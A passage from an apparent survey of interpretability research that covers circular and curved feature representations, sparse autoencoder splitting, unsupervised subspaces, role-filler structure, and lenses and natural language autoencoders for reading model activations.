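| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday on the first axis. The first coordinate is then the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Tilting the axis by 10 degrees gives every day its own value, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No axis puts the days in calendar order, because going around the circle moves the position along any axis one way and then back. The angle puts them in order, and adding 51.4 degrees always moves one day forward, even from Sunday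 to Monday.

The circle still lies in a plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can read both coordinates. Engels and colleagues therefore call such features linear but not one-dimensional. They count a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could roughly be split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. The weekday circle can't be split in either way, because its coordinates constrain each other and occur together. For example, if the first is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97.

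Engels and colleagues looked for features that a single direction can't describe by grouping SAE units with similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and plotting the results. They found days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century arranged in circles in GPT-2, and days and months arranged in circles in Mistral 7B. They intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models use the circles to calculate with days and months.

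### A circle that the calculation doesn't use

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model could instead have rotated August half a turn around a circle of twelve months.

Distributed alignment search identified the subspace that carries the result at the last token. Patching this subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from months into addition made it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The patches also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September and would be at the same point if the model used a rotation around a twelve-month circle.

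The sum appears after layer 18, but probes couldn't reliably find the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The addition uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10. The researchers had to enlarge these circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, so other parts of the activation may also carry the sum.

These results show that even when activations form a clear shape, the network may do its calculation in a different representation. The model could still read "August" from the month circle at the start.

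### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

Drawing a ring through seven points also suggests that the positions between them mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by moving an activation around the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps. When they did this in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The stable regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes.

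An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it steered the model in layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes. They argue that this layer is so close to the end of the model that a mixture of two days translates almost directly into a mixture of output probabilities, while changes made in earlier layers pass through many more layers that can amplify or suppress them.

They then looked for properties that might fill the gaps between neighbouring days on the ring, which were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding a time of day moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, and adding phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours.

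Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either, because they moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. In ordinary web text, the context shifted the activations for all seven days together, and subtracting this shift left seven clusters.

The circle therefore shows which days are neighbours, but the model seems to treat the days as seven separate states. Part of the sensitivity pattern came from the model's scores for the names of weekdays, which makes that evidence less direct than the other tests. Weekdays are also themselves discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for future work.

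### Counting characters along a line

Character counts are a stronger case for curves. Many texts have a fixed line width, and a model trained on them has to predict when a line ends. It receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

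When the researchers averaged the residual stream activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because the curve rises fairly steadily along one direction. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the other dimensions are unimportant.

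To test whether the model uses this subspace, the researchers ran a prompt that was 42 characters into a line and replaced the part of the activation in the subspace's six dimensions with the average for other character counts. This changed whether the model predicted a new line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on predictions only when a new line came next.

One dimension would be too few partly because, with 150 counts along a line, either the largest counts would need very long vectors or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Normalisation makes this worse because it removes most of the information in a vector's length.

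The other problem is comparing the count with the line width. An attention head compares vectors by multiplying them, and multiplying two plain numbers doesn't show how close they are. A count of 42 on a 50-character line gives 2,100, while a count of 60 on a 100-character line gives 6,000, although the first line is much nearer its end. If the count $c$ and width $w$ are instead angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$ on a circle, a head can rotate one by $\delta$ before comparing them:

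$$q \cdot k = \cos(\theta_c + \delta - \theta_w)$$

This value is highest when the count is a certain distance below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the real curves. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors was at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices raised it to nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. Other heads used different offsets, because the first head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

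Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues had started with ten learned features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three active features were enough to locate a count on the curve. They call the many small pieces and interactions that such features produce a "complexity tax", which a geometric description can reduce. However, finding the geometry took a lot of work, and would be harder for a concept that researchers can't easily measure. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up in open models, also found SAE features that peak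 at particular positions, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

### How an SAE breaks up a curve

The weekday circle shows why an SAE splits a curve into pieces. Four units, one for each direction along the two axes, could reconstruct every day. Tuesday would need two of them, with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, for a total of 1.40. In a dictionary with one unit per day, Tuesday needs only its own unit, with a strength of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the seven-unit dictionary, although no unit in it describes the circle.

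In the Goodfire study *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a shape. In compact capture, a small set of shared units covers the whole shape. In shattering, different units cover separate parts of the shape. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many units with overlapping ranges are active. In tests on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, the outcome depended on how many units could be active at once. Compact capture worked best with about four active units.

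The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution, meaning that rebuilding a curve took many more units than the curve has dimensions. Some of the units for years were active on years ending in the same digit, while others covered a decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature curve with a unit for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the units belong to one scale.

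To find such groups automatically, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each unit $i$ was active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$), then fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $b_i$ accounts for how often a unit is active overall. A strongly positive $J_{ij}$ means two units tend to be active together, while a strongly negative one means they tend to exclude each other, as units covering neighbouring pieces of a shattered curve would. Either suggests that the units may belong to the same shape.

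For colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups better than comparing the units' directions, as Engels and colleagues had done. The researchers also found an unexpected group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. But the check used only three units from each of the three known shapes, and the researchers call the method a workaround because units that respond to several things blur the groups.

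Splitting a shape into separate units can be reasonable. If a model treats weekdays as seven states, as the spokes experiments suggest, seven units may describe them better than a continuous ring. But for character counts, where the model rotates and compares entire curves, separate units hide more of the computation.

### Subspaces found without labels

Another approach is to divide the activation space directly. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn a rotation $R$, cut the rotated activation into blocks of coordinates, and minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block:

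$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat{h}^{(s)}_n, \hat{h}^{(s)}_{n^*}\big), \qquad \hat{h}_n = R h_n$$

Here $\hat{h}^{(s)}_n$ is block $s$ of activation $n$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block. Suppose each activation records one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. A block that holds only colour has ten possible values, so most activations have a close neighbour. A block that mixes colour and shape may have a hundred, so the activations are more spread out. During training, the method merges blocks that still share a lot of information.

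Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on five pieces of information from known circuits in GPT-2 Small, such as the previous token or the position of a name. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (spread evenly across subspaces) to near 1 (concentrated in a few). The subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of SAE units and 0.38 for the better PCA baseline. Huang and Hahn chose the method's settings using these same tests, which favours it. Without adjustment for the subspaces' size or variance, SAE groups did better on two of the five tests.

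Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that first stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model chose "Literature", the answer from the prompt, about 60% of the time. This rose to 100% when they patched one subspace with activations from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored knowledge. The same subspace had no such effect when they disrupted only the copying of the answer from the prompt. Another subspace mattered mainly for copying.

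This suggests that the method can separate two routes to an answer even when neither is specified in advance. It has been less successful with small subspaces, some of which have no clear meaning. It also requires all subspaces to be perpendicular, and those in a real network may not be.

### Which word fills which role?

A plain sum of features also leaves out how they fit together. If a sentence's representation is the sum of vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by multiplying a vector for each item, the filler, by a vector for its role:

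$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of $f$ times every entry of $r$. For example, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

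The plain sum would be (3, 4) for both. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ then turn the table into an activation.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. In every layer, they then replaced the model's activations for the input with the formula's output. When they used roles suited to each task, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

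They also edited single parts of the input's structure. For example, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject, which made the model respond as if the word had moved. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

These results alone could also fit the strong linear hypothesis, with a separate direction for each pair, such as "cats as subject". The last test therefore left some pairs out when fitting the formula. If each pair had its own unrelated direction, the formula would place items from the missing pairs no better than chance, which with three missing pairs means being right one time in six. It did much better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic when several pairs were missing.

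The formula is much more restricted than the flexible nonlinear maps that can fit almost any network. In smaller models, it failed when the roles were unsuitable, even if those roles gave it more parameters. But researchers have to propose the roles in advance, and the tasks used narrow templates. A good fit also doesn't show how the network produces these vectors.

### Patterns in the data or in the network?

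Curves, subspaces and role-filler products all describe activations, which depend on the input data as well as the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that studying each layer's activations in isolation is likely to reveal features of the activations that are not features of the model. In one example, every input $(x, y)$ lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. A researcher would find the curve in the activations, although the network never uses it.

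In another example, activations represent blue and red squares and circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four units would learn one unit for each combination of colour and shape, because then only one has to be active at a time. The activations alone can't show whether the computation uses these combinations or the separate properties.

A third example is an MLP that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. The next layer uses only one combination of them, so nine of the ten dimensions have no effect on the output. Nothing in the SAE or PCA objective favors the dimension that does. One reader pointed out that PCA on the gradients would find it, but gradients already contain information about what the network does next.

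Other readers of the post replied that researchers can check a feature by intervening on it, and that a "red square" unit is useful even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The authors answered that the second argument would equally justify using neurons, which describe the activations without error. They accepted that their examples were not conclusive, which was why the post's title says "may be".

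The replies are convincing if the goal is to detect a concept, but less so if it is to explain a computation. The month circle in Llama-3.1-8B is a partial real-world example of the problem, since it is easy to find but plays no visible part in the addition. The character-counting study gets around this by using learned features to find the curves, then examining the weights of the attention heads to see how the model compares them.

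In 2022, Black and colleagues raised an early form of this objection when they proposed describing networks by polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of the input space. In a simple ReLU network, the same neurons are active throughout a region, so the network acts as a single linear function there. The boundaries depend on the network's weights, not on where the data clusters. The same direction can have a different effect on the other side of a boundary, so it may be a reliable unit of description only in areas with few boundaries.

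The Apollo post proposes using more information about the computation. Transcoders and other methods that draw on several layers do this to some extent, but the post suggests that the standard versions have similar problems. A more radical option is to look for a way to split the weights themselves into simple parts that correspond to different mechanisms. In the example with coloured shapes, the weights that read colour would treat a red square and a red circle alike, which would show that colour is a separate variable.

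This search is difficult because a network has many more weights than activations. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden activations at each position, but each of its two matrices has about 2.4 million weights. Researchers have begun to develop methods for it, including VPD, whose results Linsefors used to argue against superposition in MLP neurons.

Decomposing the weights wouldn't remove the need for data, either. As one reply to the post points out, if a classifier separates A from B, a researcher can't tell from its weights whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

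## Can an activation be translated into words?

Researchers still have to label what they find with probes, neurons, learned features and curves, but other methods produce words directly. A lens gives a ranked list of single tokens for any activation. Describers, which are language models that take an activation as input, write sentences about it. Sentences are easier to read than token lists, but it is harder to tell whether they reflect what is in the activation or are plausible guesses.

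### Three lenses in one notation

A lens applies the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, usually after a correction:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, sets $M_\ell$ to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero, as if the remaining layers would leave the activation unchanged. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$, and earlier ones may store a concept along a different direction. The paper cites Belrose and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

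Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which trains $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. This objective rewards any clue to the final prediction, even one the model doesn't use.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026. It has no $b_\ell$, and its matrix is an average derivative:

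$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{L,t'}$ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix showing how much a small change in each coordinate of $h_{\ell,t}$ changes each final coordinate. It varies from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. This gives one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes a single multiplication.

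The lens scores token $w$ by comparing $h_\ell$ with the direction $J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for $w$, written as a column. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this is also the best direction for steering towards the token across contexts, for very small steps. A probe's direction is not guaranteed to be the best for steering in this sense.

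### A middle layer with rotated coordinates

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Italy" with the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "Egypt" with (0, 1). A middle layer stores "Italy" along the second axis, and the later layers rotate it clockwise by about 90 degrees. On a prompt about Italy, the middle layer's activation is (0.2, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens scores "Italy" at 0.2 and "Egypt" at 1, so it ranks the wrong country first.

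To build a J-lens, we take the derivative of the later layers on two other prompts. If they rotate the vector by 80 degrees on one and by 100 degrees on the other, the average is

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 0.17 & 0.98 \\ -0.98 & 0.17 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.17 & 0.98 \\ -0.98 & -0.17 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.98 \\ -0.98 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by (0.2, 1) gives (0.98, −0.20), so the J-lens correctly names "Italy".

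Averaging works here because the matrices for the two prompts are nearly the same. If the later layers rotated the vector by 0 degrees on one prompt and by 180 degrees on the other, the matrices would average to zero and the lens would give no information about the activation.

### What the J-lens finds

The Anthropic researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the readouts from Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the top token at part of the word "crookedly" was "orange".

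The J-lens was the most reliable of the three lenses on all six kinds of prompt used to test whether they could recover a known intermediate step, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens did worst. On a question with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, "red" had already displaced "Mars" in the tuned lens's readout 38% of the way through the model. The tuned lens was also the best at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was the worst, so a lens that predicts the model's output well can be poor at recovering the steps before it.

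In an outside comparison of the J-lens and the older logit lens on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for tokens that the model represented but suppressed in its answer. In layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens found such tokens on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, so the logit lens missed fairly little there.

### Swapping one concept for another

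To test whether the model uses the concepts in a readout, the researchers exchanged two of them inside the activation. If the columns of $V$ are the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", the swap is

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of the two directions in $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", $h'$ contains 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. After this swap the model answered 6 instead of 8.

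On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model does go through the intermediate step, and that the direction for "spider" didn't work only because it contained a little of the answer, "8".

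The same swap can also affect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across 192 trials of this kind with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps of number words failed most often, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because their J-lens directions don't match the directions the model uses.

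J-lens directions account for a small share of the variance in activations but have a large effect on the model's answers. There are more J-lens directions than stream dimensions, so the researchers looked for combinations of at most about 25 of them. These combinations never explained more than 10% of the variance. In another test, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of trials.

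### What survives when the directions are removed

Some tasks don't depend on what the lens shows. The researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Sonnet then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

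Character counting gave a similar result. When Sonnet continued a text with a fixed line width, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked Sonnet for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Models can store a character count along a curve and use it to break lines, but the J-lens can miss that representation.

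In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. Even the heaviest version of this removal barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, odd-one-out puzzles or finding an answer in a passage, but it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on analogies, open trivia questions, ciphers, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working.

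The researchers call the tasks that survived "automatic" and the others "flexible". The results don't fit this division neatly, since multiple-choice knowledge questions survived but open trivia questions didn't, although both can require recalling a single fact. Perhaps producing an answer depends more on these directions than recognising one does. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the directions.

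### Where the J-lens fails

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related, which role-filler descriptions are meant to do. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

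The lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens may fail there, or those layers may not contain anything that a word could describe. One experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model itself changes at about this depth. The researchers replaced a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the mixture, but from 38% of the way through the model onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other.

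There is also evidence that the lens is at fault. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared the average derivative with the best linear prediction of the model's final vectors from $h$. If $y = f(h)$ is the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions, the slope of the best linear prediction is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\, \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

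An identity due to the statistician Charles Stein implies that the average derivative of $f$ exactly equals $W^*$ when $h$ is Gaussian. For example, let $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative is 3 and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. If $h$ is always −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1.

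Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the rest of the network isn't linear. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they were larger in earlier layers, so at least some of the noise in those layers probably comes from the lens.

### Why the average picks out concepts

A good linear fit doesn't fully explain why the J-lens finds intermediate steps. The tuned lens is also a fitted linear map, and it tends to skip them.

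Wang and Reid (2026) offer a better explanation in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They tested Qwen3.6-27B on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", where the model has to infer "Italy". At 39 layers from the output, the readout's top token matched the model's final choice only 2% of the time, yet the lens still recovered "Italy". Over that many layers, the derivatives differ so much between prompts that most of the average cancels out, as with the rotations of 0 and 180 degrees. The few directions with consistent effects across prompts remain, including those for concepts with names. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ostrow and colleagues, that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across contexts.

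The J-lens averages over all later positions, but most of the effect is on nearby ones. When Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the derivative for each pair of positions, a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together. The others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

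Building the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives raised the average score for recovering intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1. Using only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5, so the weaker pairs aren't all noise. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, and they tested only one model.

### Better lenses and longer concepts

The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is another attempt to reduce the noise. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivative within each, and takes a weighted sum of the eight matrices. The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step, such as asking for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. The readouts improve, but the lens depends on labelled examples, so good results on similar tasks are less impressive than they would be for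 the original lens.

Concept Lens, from Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extends lenses to phrases. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The J-lens shows "black" but can't show "black hole". Concept Lens works in two steps:

1. It gives the model the prompt together with a token from the lens, such as "black", and collects possible completions.
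2. It puts each candidate phrase into a fixed, unrelated prompt, records the resulting activations, and uses them to make a direction for the phrase. It then compares this direction with the original activation.

Across 2,400 questions and five models, this method ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens. An older method that needs a list of phrases in advance reached 21.7%. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, success rose to between 80% and 99%, so the main difficulty is generating the right phrase. The model could generate candidates from the prompt alone, but each candidate's score depends on the activation, not on how likely the model was to generate it.

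Researchers can also combine J-lens directions to describe a broader property. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged the directions for words of doubt and subtracted those for words of certainty. They did this separately for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Steering models along the resulting directions made them hesitate even on simple questions.

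### Models with loops and memory

Some models run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B, for example, passes each token through its 48 layers four times. When Wang and Reid fitted a J-lens from its early loops to the final output, the readouts were mostly punctuation, but lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful words from the second loop onwards. Ouro turns its state into something close to a token prediction at the end of each loop and then encodes it again, and a single average matrix can't track a concept through that step. In Huginn, another looped model, the lens worked across only about two repetitions. A readout without meaningful words may therefore mean only that the lens was fitted to an output too far from the activation, not that the activation contains no concepts.

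Mamba models carry information from one token to the next in a recurrent state instead of using attention. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), Wang and Reid fitted J-lenses to this state as well as to the residual stream. In Mamba-2, the state lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the residual-stream lens on all six kinds of prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.80 on order-of-operations problems, compared with 0.46 for the residual-stream lens, but only 0.10 on poetry.

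Swaps were less successful in these models. In two-step tasks, replacing one country with another often made the model output the new country's name instead of answering the question about it. A direction can work well for reading a concept and for making the model output it, even if later steps use a different direction.

### Training a model to describe activations

The simplest methods for translating an activation into words need no training. In Patchscopes and SelfIE, for example, a researcher inserts an activation into a prompt in place of a token and asks the model to describe it. Later researchers trained models to answer questions about activations, using examples in which the text that produced the activation determined the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They can answer a specific question, such as what language a text is in, but researchers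 can train them only on questions with known answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same method. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

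- The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces the embedding of one special token. It then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

If $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbaliser and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared error over activations $h$ and explanations $z$:

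$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \left[\, \|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2 \,\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point.

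This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled explanations even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given passages of text and asked to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists.

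They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

If always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

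The explanations also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, and scores improved over training in all three models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Opus 4.6, where most of the final score came from the earlier training on summaries. A language model that could read the original text would also do well on these tests, so they don't show that NLAs reveal anything beyond the text.

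### Does the description report the activation?

The verbaliser never receives the original text, but it is a full language model, so it can infer a likely text from the activation and invent the rest. Its initial training also taught it to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could describe structure that isn't in the activation.

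The explanations get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

An explanation can contain such errors and still produce a good reconstruction. When the researchers deleted claims from explanations, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the passage did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. The reconstructor can still use the name of the wrong Korean source as evidence that the text is about Korean history, so training can reward a false detail that indicates the right topic.

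There is also good evidence that the explanations carry real information. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the two parts weren't passing information through a hidden code in the wording. Some explanations led to discoveries the researchers could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language.

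They also tested explanations by editing them. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. They changed this to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit could just be adding a direction that promotes the word "mouse", so a second test is more convincing. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus usually gave one even though the user had asked for an odd number. Editing the explanation to say that even numbers would be penalised made odd answers more common than a random change did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

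These edits show that the reconstructor can turn text into directions that affect the model. They are weaker evidence for the original explanations, because a researcher could write both versions of the text without using the verbaliser.

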